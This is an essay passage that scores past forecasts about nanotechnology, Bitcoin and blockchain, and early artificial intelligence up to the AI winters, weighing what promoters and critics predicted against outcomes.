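The government's National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has lasted, though its budget may be shrinking. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* reports a record request of $2.2 billion for 2025. The request for 2026 was only $1.45 billion. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts total funding since 2001, including the 2026 request, at nearly $47 billion. In 2025 a National Academies review recommended that Congress rename the initiative the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and concentrate on shared laboratories and instruments, which are useful but far short of the next industrial revolution.

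### How Roco and a critic judged the results

Roco made a more detailed forecast than the trillion-dollar one, predicting four generations of products, according to the National Research Council committee's 2006 report. The first, passive materials such as coatings, had appeared from 2001, and the second, active devices such as transistors and targeted drugs, from about 2005. He expected three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts around 2010, and systems in which each molecule had its own structure and function around 2015.

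About ten years after the NNI began, Roco and some 250 other experts published a retrospective. Its chapter *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development* concluded that the applications had proved viable and that extreme predictions, both hopeful and fearful, had receded. In *NanoBusiness Interview*, Roco told Waite that he expected commercialisation to become a powerful source of jobs and wealth over the next decade. The judgement about applications was fair, but Roco was assessing a programme he had helped to design, and the later generations in his forecast were not yet due.

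Predictions about nanotechnology can be hard to score even after their dates have passed. Roco expected molecular systems around 2015, and Oxford Nanopore now sells machines that read DNA as it passes through a tiny protein pore. On a generous reading, these machines could count as the systems he predicted, but he may have meant something much more elaborate.

Tim Harper, a critic with inside knowledge as the founder of Cientifica, argues in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* (2026) that the investment bubble failed but the technology did not. In his view, governments expected nanotechnology to become a visible industry too quickly and often underestimated how deeply it would spread into existing ones. He thinks the firms that did best often sold instruments such as microscopes or supplied materials to established manufacturers, while some companies with impressive science, such as NanoInk,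 could not find enough customers.

Harper recalls that Cientifica warned in 2003 that the phrase "nanotechnology market" was close to meaningless. But a few years later, according to Nanowerk, the firm forecast that this market would reach $2.95 trillion by 2015. Harper admits that the forecasts "opened doors", so a firm could have reason to publish a number it doubted.

### Scoring a forecast when the word has changed

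The forecast of a trillion-dollar market by 2015 was right if we count the full price of every product that uses nanotechnology, about ten times too high if we count only the price premium, and perhaps 200 times too high if we count only the materials. If "nanotechnology" means assemblers, there was no market. More sales data can't settle which of these assessments is right, because each measures something different.

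Changes in what counts as nanotechnology can also distort judgments of past promises. Officials who want to show what the NNI has achieved can include chips and vaccines, which makes the promises look better. Ordinary users unintentionally leave out successful products. Harper points out that customers think of Oxford Nanopore as a sequencing company, and few people who buy a television with quantum dots would say they had bought nanotechnology. As successful products lose the label, the word gradually comes to mean whatever hasn't arrived yet, and past promises look worse than they were.

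The fairest way to score a forecast is by the definition its author used at the time. Drexler's forecasts can be scored this way because he described his machines in detail and gave rough dates for some of their effects. Lux also made fairly specific predictions in 2004, including that 23 per cent of drugs and 21 per cent of cars would incorporate emerging nanotechnology by 2014. These predictions are still hard to check, because nobody keeps a register of products that contain nanotechnology and companies seldom advertise its use.

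## Has cryptocurrency done what its builders and backers predicted?

Forecasts for nanotechnology are hard to score because nobody agreed on what to count. The market price of Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, can settle a bet between two investors, but it is much less useful for judging whether people buy groceries with bitcoin, or whether banks and shipping companies have rebuilt their records around the technology. People are still tempted to score every claim about bitcoin by its price because the price is always available.

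### What Nakamoto proposed

In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, Satoshi Nakamoto proposed a way for two people to pay each other online without a bank. The name is a pseudonym, and nobody has established who used it. Nakamoto complained that banks have to mediate disputes, and that the cost of doing so makes very small payments impractical.

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could send the same coin to two people. A bank prevents this by keeping the official record of payments. Nakamoto proposed sharing the record among many computers instead. Owners sign each payment with a secret key and announce it to the network. Computers gather recent payments into a "block" and race to find a number that, when combined with the block and put through a standard formula, gives a result starting with enough zeros. They can only find it by trial and error. The winner adds the block to the chain and receives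 new coins. Each block includes a code computed from the previous block, so anyone who wanted to erase an old payment would have to redo the puzzle for that block and every later one, fast enough to overtake the rest of the network.

Suppose an attacker has a share $q$ of the network's computing power and honest users have the larger share $p = 1 - q$. The attacker's chance of ever catching up from $z$ blocks behind is

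$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^z,$$

which shrinks quickly as $z$ grows. Nakamoto also allowed for the blocks an attacker might prepare in secret while the seller waits. Against an attacker with 10 per cent of the power, a seller who waits for five blocks cuts the risk below one in a thousand. Against one with 30 per cent, the seller needs 24. With a new block every ten minutes, that means waiting 50 minutes or four hours.

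Bitcoin's design works, and the network has run almost continuously since January 2009. The big thefts have mostly hit exchanges, where many owners keep their coins. Exchanges are the kind of intermediary Nakamoto wanted to make unnecessary. Mawson (2026) reports in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* that the exchange Binance lost $6.3 billion to a hack in October 2026.

Builders and backers went on to make three predictions, which need to be judged separately: Bitcoin would become money for daily payments, its price would rise, and its shared ledger, the blockchain, would reorganise finance, trade and the web.

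### Money for daily payments

In January 2009 Nakamoto wrote in *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, an email thread about the software's first version, that it would be surprising "if 10 years from now we're not using electronic currency in some way". Millions of people owned some by 2019, so the forecast was right, but "in some way" made it easy to fulfill. Nakamoto also imagined people paying a website a few cents as easily as dropping coins into a vending machine, but in December 2017 the average fee for a bitcoin payment reached about $55.

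Fees rise because space in each block is limited, which Nakamoto had not expected to be a problem. In a 2009 email to the software engineer Mike Hearn, Nakamoto wrote that Visa handled about 15 million internet purchases a day and that bitcoin could already handle far more on existing hardware. In recent years the network has handled roughly half a million transactions a day, about 3 per cent of the Visa figure.

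Nakamoto may still have been right about the hardware. 15 million transactions a day, at 250 bytes each, come to less than 4 gigabytes, which a business could easily store. But few ordinary users would want to process that much data, and if only large companies keep the ledger, everyone else has to trust them. jib and Nakamoto (2010) argued about this on a web forum in *Scalability*, and Nakamoto accepted that a few "big server farms" would eventually run the network. Most later developers rejected this and kept blocks small. Hearn, who had become a developer himself, argued against them and lost. In January 2016 he declared bitcoin had failed and sold his coins.

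El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021. The government offered $30 in bitcoin to every citizen who downloaded its payment app, and the law required businesses to accept bitcoin if they had the technical means. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten then surveyed 1,800 households. More than 60 per cent of those who had downloaded the app made no transactions after spending the $30, and only about a fifth of businesses took bitcoin. People preferred cash and did not trust bitcoin. In a later survey by the Central American University, about 92 per cent of Salvadorans said they had not used it in 2024.

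In January 2025, under a $1.4 billion loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador's legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary and ended the payment of taxes in it. The country was a hard test for bitcoin because it already used the US dollar. Bitcoin might have done better against a collapsing currency, but few promoters of a currency will ever get more help from a government.

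In the United States, too, few people buy things with bitcoin. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, 7 per cent of adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, and about 1 per cent had bought something with it.

### An asset that rises in price

Hal Finney, a cryptographer who was among the first people to run the software, is often credited with predicting in 2009 that a bitcoin would be worth $10 million. He did no such thing. In a reply to Nakamoto, he offered "an amusing thought experiment" in which bitcoin became the world's dominant payment system and all its coins together were worth as much as all the world's household wealth. He had found estimates of $100 trillion to $300 trillion for that wealth. Taking a middle value,

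$$\frac{\$200\text{ trillion}}{20\text{ million coins}} = \$10\text{ million per coin}.$$

Generating a coin then cost a few cents' worth of computing, so success would pay about 100 million to one. Finney thought the odds might be slim but asked whether they were really 100 million to one against.

Finney's scenario was flawed because a dominant currency doesn't have to be worth as much as everything people own. Americans price their houses in dollars, but the dollars in circulation are worth far less than the houses. The bet was still excellent. A bitcoin was worth roughly $42,000 in early December 2026, so someone who had generated one for ten cents would have multiplied the money about 420,000 times. That price was still less than 0.5 per cent of his figure.

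The venture capitalist Tim Draper made dated forecasts. In September 2014, when a bitcoin cost about $400, he predicted $10,000 within three years, and the price got there about two months late. In April 2018 he predicted $250,000 by 2022. The price at the end of 2022 was about $16,500, so his forecast was about 15 times the actual price.

Bitcoin's price has repeatedly crashed and then passed its old peak. The table gives rounded prices. The 2025 peak comes from Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*. The latest price is calculated from the total value of all bitcoin, about $840 billion, given in cash.ch's *Bitcoin-Crash geht weiter*.

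| Peak | Later low | Fall | Old peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32, June 2011 | $2, November 2011 | 94% | early 2013 |
| $1,150, late 2013 | $170, January 2015 | 85% | early 2017 |
| $19,700, December 2017 | $3,200, December 2018 | 84% | December 2020 |
| $69,000, November 2021 | $15,500, November 2022 | 78% | March 2024 |
| $126,000, October 2025 | $42,000, December 2026 (so far) | 67% | not yet |

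cash.ch calculates that the price in December 2026 was still about 54 times what it had been ten years earlier. Anyone who had bought five years earlier had lost more than 20 per cent.

Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*, considers whether the historical pattern points to a recovery in 2027, but notes that investors have withdrawn $6.2 billion from bitcoin funds. Bitcoin has recovered from all four of its previous downturns, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. People also remember bitcoin because it recovered, and many other tokens did not survive. The data company CoinGecko found that more than half of the nearly 7 million tokens launched since 2021 had stopped trading by early 2025.

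Some of bitcoin's critics were as overconfident as its promoters. In June 2011, with the price below $20, the Forbes columnist Tim Worstall wrote an article called "So, That's the End of Bitcoin Then". In November 2022, when a coin cost about $17,000, two European Central Bank officials described bitcoin as on "the road to irrelevance". The price later rose to more than seven times that level, and even after the crash of 2026 it was still more than double. The economist Kenneth Rogoff said in 2018 that bitcoin was a lot more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000 in ten years. It passed $100,000 in December 2024, and Rogoff has since admitted that he misjudged it, although the ten years don't end until 2028.

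Hearn's 2016 verdict was partly right. Bitcoin did not grow into the large payment network that he and Nakamoto had discussed. But he also expected its price to fall in the long run, and at the end of 2026 it was about a hundred times higher than when he left.

### A ledger for finance, trade and the web

From about 2015, consultants and executives began to argue that the blockchain mattered more than bitcoin. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a March 2015 survey of 816 executives and experts in information technology, of whom 57.9 per cent expected 10 per cent of global GDP to be "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025. The average expected date was 2027, but the World Economic Forum excluded respondents who answered "never", so the average was earlier than the group as a whole expected.

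The question was badly framed, because GDP is a year's production, which nobody stores. The most generous way to score it is to compare the value of all cryptocurrencies with world GDP. At their peak in October 2025 they were worth a little over $4 trillion, under 4 per cent of GDP. By December 2026 the total had dropped to just under $1.6 trillion, according to cash.ch, or about 1.3 per cent. Nearly all of this was the price of tokens. Ordinary assets recorded on blockchains, such as bonds and property, were worth a tiny fraction of one per cent of GDP.

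The survey report also overstated the starting point, putting the value of all bitcoin at around $20 billion, or 0.025 per cent of world GDP. About 14 million coins existed in 2015, so each would have had to be worth some $1,400, more than bitcoin had ever reached. The true total was nearer $4 billion, so the 58 per cent were expecting about 2,000-fold growth in ten years, perhaps without knowing it.

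The respondents did better on another question in the survey, but that result is weaker evidence of foresight. About 73 per cent expected a government to collect tax through a blockchain by 2025. Ohio began letting businesses pay taxes in bitcoin in 2018, through a company that converted the coins into dollars. The state stopped within a year, after fewer than ten businesses had reportedly used the service.

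In June, Gartner (2019) forecast that blockchain would add slightly more than $176 billion of business value by 2025 and over $3.1 trillion by 2030, which required growth of about 77 per cent a year between those dates. In October, Gartner (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion figure but said that half of it, about $1.55 trillion, would arrive by 2025. That was nearly nine times its June forecast for the same year. Companies don't report the business value added by blockchain in their accounts, so nobody can say which 2025 figure was closer.

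Gartner also warned in June that many chief information officers overestimated what blockchain could do in the short term, and that companies would have to replace 90 per cent of their existing blockchain systems by 2021. In October it said it expected applications that used tokens and had no central controller to begin gaining traction in about three years, and that they could break monopolies in online commerce and advertising. Amazon, Google and Meta still dominate those markets.

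In *Time for trust* (2020), the consultancy PwC forecast that blockchain would add $422 billion to world GDP by 2025. It also expected most businesses to be using the technology in some form by then, which was almost certainly wrong.

Insiders were divided at the time. Deloitte (2018) found that 44 per cent of its American respondents considered blockchain overhyped, up from 34 per cent in 2016, and took the growing doubt as a sign that pragmatists were taking over. In its next survey, Deloitte (2019) found that 53 per cent of respondents considered blockchain a critical priority. According to Gartner (2022), between 2016 and 2021 an average of 45 per cent of chief information officers said their organisations had no interest in it.

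### Two abandoned projects

In December 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange decided to replace CHESS, the system that settles share trades and records share ownership, with one based on a distributed ledger. It hoped to switch over around the end of 2020. After several delays it hired the consultancy Accenture to review the project. Accenture found the software only 63 per cent complete and doubted that the design could meet the exchange's needs. The exchange stopped work in November 2022, wrote off about A$250 million before tax, and later offered up to A$70 million to brokers and others who had prepared for the change. A year after stopping work, it chose a conventional system from Tata Consultancy Services.

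In 2024 Australia's securities regulator sued the exchange, alleging that it had misled the market in February 2022 by announcing that the project was "progressing well". If the allegation is right, people inside the project had doubts that the public statements concealed.

Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line, and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018 to replace the paperwork that follows a container between ports, customs offices and shippers. They announced its closure in November 2022 and shut it down in early 2023. Maersk said the platform was viable but could not cover its costs because not all of the industry had joined. Some rival shipping lines had been reluctant to put their data on a platform that Maersk partly owned. Maersk and IBM did not publish the total cost. Gartner's *Blockchain Technology* had predicted that blockchain would support the movement and tracking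 of $2 trillion of goods and services a year by 2023.

The two projects failed for different reasons. Brokers already trusted the Australian exchange to keep the record, so a technology designed for people who don't trust one another offered them too little benefit to justify its complexity. Competing shipping lines didn't trust one another, but a common ledger could not make them willing to share data. Some firms have had more success. JPMorgan Chase said in 2024 that its blockchain network was moving more than $2 billion a day on average. That is a real business, though the bank moves around $10 trillion a day in total.

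### Stablecoins

Stablecoins are the best evidence that cryptocurrency is useful for payments. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The issuer invests customers' dollars in safe assets such as Treasury bills and keeps the interest. Users can send the tokens abroad in minutes at any hour, and people in countries with high inflation can save in dollars without an American bank account.

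The largest stablecoin, Tether, had about $4 billion in circulation at the start of 2020. cash.ch reported $156 billion in December 2026, nearly 40 times as much. In 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to back their coins fully with reserves. Much stablecoin activity still comes from traders moving money between cryptocurrencies, so the amount in circulation overstates how much people use stablecoins to pay for goods and services. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on a trading mechanism instead of full reserves, collapsed in May 2022, and holders of it and its sister token lost about $40 billion.

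Stablecoins only partly support Nakamoto's idea. They move over shared ledgers, as Nakamoto intended, but their value depends on a company keeping its promise to redeem them, and Tether can freeze a customer's tokens. The builders were right that people wanted a faster way to pay across borders, but most users turned out not to mind trusting an intermediary.

### What the price can't tell us

On 3 December 2026 bitcoin fell by as much as 15 per cent, according to Hindustan Times, after the US National Security Agency and several technology companies urged a faster move to stronger encryption. Nobody had broken bitcoin, and Business Today's *Bitcoin crashes 13% below $52,000* reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, quotes an analyst at the research firm Bernstein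 who called the price "a prediction market" on whether developers would upgrade bitcoin's security before quantum computers arrived. If they do, the price could recover even if nobody new starts using bitcoin.

The price also depended on expected interest rates and on the appeal of shares in artificial intelligence companies, which had been drawing speculators away for two years. Bitcoin was worth three times as much in October 2025 as it was fourteen months later, but its uses were much the same on both dates. Anyone who judged it by price would have called it era-defining in 2021, a failure in 2022, era-defining again in 2025 and doubtful in 2026.

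A high price doesn't show that bitcoin is era-defining. The world's gold is worth far more than all the bitcoin ever was, and nobody thinks gold is reorganising the economy. To judge bitcoin as money or as a ledger, we need to know how many people pay with it and which institutions depend on it. By those measures, cryptocurrency has so far had a modest effect outside stablecoins, though the technology is less than twenty years old.

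### Forecasters who own the coins

A bitcoin owner who predicts a higher price can help to bring it about, because the price depends directly on how many people want to own the coins. Nakamoto made this point in January 2009, suggesting that it might make sense to get some bitcoin in case it caught on, and that if enough people thought so, it would become "a self fulfilling prophecy". Lewis Strauss's prediction of cheap electricity could not lower the cost of reactors in this way.

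In 2014 Draper bought nearly 30,000 bitcoins that the US government had seized from an online drug market. At a price of $42,000 per bitcoin, a forecast that raised the price by 1 per cent would add about $12.6 million to the value of a holding that size. Draper may well have believed his forecasts, and buying the coins is some evidence that he did, but we can't tell from his public statements how sure he was. In 2017 the software entrepreneur John McAfee promised that bitcoin would reach $1 million by the end of 2020, but early in 2020 he called the prediction a ruse to attract new users.

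Firms that sell cryptocurrency investments have a similar interest. Hindustan Times' *Bitcoin struggles to hold $60,000 as crypto market lags behind stock gains* reports that one of them, CoinShares, expected bitcoin to trade between $60,000 and $90,000 in 2027. Within days of that report, the price was close to $40,000. The forecast could still come true, but the price would now have to rise by more than 40 per cent to reach the bottom of the range. Critics can have interests too. Banks compete with cryptocurrencies for payments, and the European Central Bank has been developing a digital euro.

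Ownership also affects whose forecasts we hear. People buy and hold when they expect the price to rise, and sell when they lose faith. A survey of bitcoin owners in February 2016 would have missed Hearn, who knew the software as well as almost anyone but had sold his coins the month before.

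## What did AI researchers predict before each AI winter?

In 1957, the founders of artificial intelligence could not own shares in the field, so they had no stake that a bold forecast could make more valuable. They did need grants, and some had staked their careers on the subject, but their forecasts probably reflect what they believed more closely than a bitcoin investor's price target reflects what the investor believes. They also gave dates, so we can check whether their forecasts came true on time.

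Artificial intelligence, or AI, is the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. It has since gone through two AI winters, periods when funding and confidence fell sharply. The first was in the 1970s, and the second began in the late 1980s.

### What the founders predicted

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a talk Simon gave on 14 November 1957. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred computers from competing. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Critics would accept a computer's music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value". And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such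 programs.

Simon and Newell pointed out that operations research had dealt with problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, and that most of an executive's decisions aren't like that. They thought computers would be able to tackle those decisions too by using heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to an answer without checking every possibility. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that used heuristics to prove theorems in logic. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work and mostly failed on the others because it ran out of time or memory.

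They had little other evidence, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One program could tell an A from an O, another designed small electric motors, and a third played a fair game of checkers.

In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks the remark is less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving.

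That advantage was only comparative, however. A company with one machine that can both keep accounts and drive an earthmover will use it for the accounts if that saves more money, and will keep hiring drivers. Simon's forecast about jobs was therefore mild, but his forecast about what machines would be able to do was as strong as it sounds. He understood the economics of automation much better than he judged the speed of the technology. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well, though it mainly concerns how people and machines divide the work. A 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books defending Simon's book also insisted that automation had not, on balance, pushed workers out of the labour market.

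Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century. If it did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he put the date at 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years.

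| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Computer proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Critics admire a computer's music (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Programs wrote convincing imitations of Bach by the 1990s |
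| Most psychological theories are programs (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Some are, but most are not |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1980 | Not by then |
| Machines surpass the best scientists (Good, in 1962) | 1978 | Not by then |
| Few kinds of thinking remain beyond machines (Minsky) | 1990s | Not by then |

On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1976, nine years late, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. That reading is generous because the computer only checked cases for them.

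All of these forecasts were too early, most by decades. They are good evidence about Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky, but people quote them because they were bold, so they are poor evidence about colleagues who made no forecasts.

### The quotation in Life magazine

Accounts of AI hype often cite a 1970 Life article by the journalist Brad Darrach, which quotes Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. When Minsky saw the quote in print, he denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal.

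Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach. Darrach's article claimed that Shakey, a robot built at Stanford, could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers.

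Minsky's recollection isn't fully reliable either. He later said he had expected an intelligent machine in four to four hundred years, which is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967. It is safest to leave the quotation out of his score. Darrach's report that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years" deserves no more trust.

### Translation and common sense

Machine translation was the first area of AI research to lose its funding. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, one of the organisers, thought useful translation might be five years away, or perhaps three.

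Ordinary text turned out to be much harder, because a translator has to know how the world works. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work on machine translation full-time, gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen. Grammar books and dictionaries don't contain such facts, and there are far too many to write down.

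In 1966 a committee known as ALPAC told the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

The committee's chairman, John Pierce, was a research director at Bell Labs who had already argued with the optimists at a panel discussion in 1961. He told the audience that he was no expert on computers, then described some limits of the programs of the time. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, if properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. Pierce, an informed outsider, judged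 the pace of progress better than two of the leading researchers in the field, though this is only one case.

### A proof about perceptrons

The perceptron was a simple machine for recognising patterns, loosely modelled on nerve cells. When the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented it in 1958, The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

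A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is greater than some threshold $\theta$. It learns by adjusting the weights. Suppose there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and we want a "yes" when exactly one of them is on. The machine must answer "no" when both are off, so $\theta \geq 0$. It must answer "yes" when only the first is on and when only the second is on, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then

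$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \geq \theta,$$

and the machine also answers "yes" when both are on, which is wrong. No amount of learning can help, because no correct weights exist.

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of much more general results of this kind, and funding for neural network research nearly disappeared. Their proofs applied only to simple networks. Networks with more layers can easily solve the two-input problem, but nobody then had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert doubted that extra layers would help much. Minsky, who was too optimistic about AI in general, therefore underestimated the method that eventually revived it.

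### Too many possibilities

Simon and Newell's approach treated a problem as a search through possible steps. If there are $b$ choices at each step and the program looks $d$ steps ahead, it faces $b^d$ sequences. In a typical chess position a player has about 35 legal moves. Looking five moves ahead for each side means considering

$$35^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

sequences. A machine that examined a million a second, far more than any computer of the 1950s could manage, would need about 87 years. Looking one move further for each side multiplies the work by 1,225. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

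Pruning lets a program skip moves that can't affect its decision. At best, this cuts the number of sequences to about its square root, some 53 million, which the same machine could examine in under a minute. But even with pruning, looking twice as far ahead brings the number back to the original.

AI's founders knew that testing every possible answer was impractical. Minsky wrote in 1961 that it takes far too long, and that anything that reduced the search might be valuable. But he and Simon wrongly assumed that heuristics that worked on small problems would still work on larger ones.

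In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill made this failure central to a report for Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of science. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey of the field and four replies, including one by Donald Michie of Edinburgh University. Lighthill accepted two kinds of work, practical automation and the study of the brain, but thought research in between was worthwhile only if it connected them. McCarthy objected that Lighthill never argued for this way of dividing the field. It left no room for studying problem-solving as a subject in its own right, which most AI researchers wanted to do.

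The British government nevertheless ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American defence research agency, was also spending less on the field. Historians disagree about how severe this first winter was. Nils Nilsson, a researcher who later wrote a history of AI, called the decade from about 1975 a boom, because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up.

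### How many researchers shared the optimism?

Muehlhauser argues that the usual story, in which AI researchers repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed to build them, is exaggerated. He agrees that some of the founders were far too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but most early AI papers give no timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. He also thinks that after 1973 few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term, and that the excitement of the 1980s was about narrower products.

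Some people disputed the 1957 forecasts from the beginning. The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked them in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, where he sarcastically offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. In Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one person recalls reading about the chess program behind the first forecast and laughing, because he "knew too much about chess".

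Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, was more cautious than Simon. In 1963 he judged that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work in partnership for perhaps 15 years before machines could do such thinking alone, but added that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the fullest critique in 1965. Muehlhauser finds it largely correct and complains that AI researchers barely answered it.

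The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). In the poll, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent after more than 50 years. The first group was wrong, since no such computer existed in 1992, and the largest and most cautious group did best.

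The poll only partly supports Muehlhauser. It came after the translation cuts and Dreyfus's critique, so it doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1962. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie gave few details of the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the poll himself. Even in 1972, more than a quarter of the respondents held a view close to the founders'. The respondents split about evenly on whether the risk of an AI takeover was negligible or substantial. In June 1972, Michie and nine others met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose.

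McCarthy became more cautious over this period. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By April 1972 he was telling Michie that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. In 1977 he put it at five to 500 years. Muehlhauser found no comment of this kind from before 1977, but the 1972 remark shows that McCarthy had become cautious at least five years earlier, before Lighthill reported.

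Muehlhauser is therefore right that the founders did not speak for everyone, but his defence is weaker for the founders themselves. Even without the Life quotation, Minsky's 1967 forecast and Simon's 1960 forecast remain as evidence. The founders also ran the leading laboratories, so a government that asked the most eminent experts would have heard the most optimistic answers.

### Expert systems and the second winter

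In the early 1980s researchers began to succeed commercially with expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook's estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

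Expert systems worked, but they were brittle. They had no common sense to fall back on when a case lay outside their rules, and might give a confident, absurd answer. The programmer Douglas Lenat liked to point out that a medical program, if asked about a rusty car, might diagnose measles. The rules also needed constant upkeep: R1 eventually had thousands, and Digital's engineers had to change perhaps half of them each year as the company's products changed.

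Fortune reported in 1984 that AI's promoters imagined specialists pooling their knowledge in a program that would diagnose illness better than any doctor. In 1981 Japan's government announced a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge, and America and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

Many core researchers were uneasy. Patrick Winston, head of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when money was short, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a fad would again end in disappointment.

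*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the field's main American conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a worst case for five years ahead, in which Japan's project and every start-up would fail, the American military programme would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He did not expect it to happen, or "even a milder version of it".

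Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and he expected their executives to complain to the government when the groups produced nothing. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do everything he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." By then Schank had his own company, which he said he had started at about the time he got scared.

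Others on the panel disagreed. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, who had built R1, thought disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on. But when an audience member asked for other recent systems that were clearly successful, he named several and couldn't say how much their owners used the ones outside Digital. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail while government funding held steady or grew. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting.

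A milder version of Drew McDermott's worst case happened. Many AI companies used Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language most researchers preferred. The market for them collapsed in 1987, largely because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work for less money. The collapse was therefore partly a failure of specialised hardware, and some expert systems moved to cheaper machines. In the same year, DARPA's new head of computing research cut the agency's AI spending. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s after spending about $400 million. Its engineers had built fast parallel computers that few people had a use for, but not the hoped-for machines that could converse and reason like people.

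Ohlander correctly predicted what would happen to the companies but was wrong about the government. Even Drew McDermott, who gave the clearest warning on the panel, was too optimistic, because he thought the danger was unlikely.

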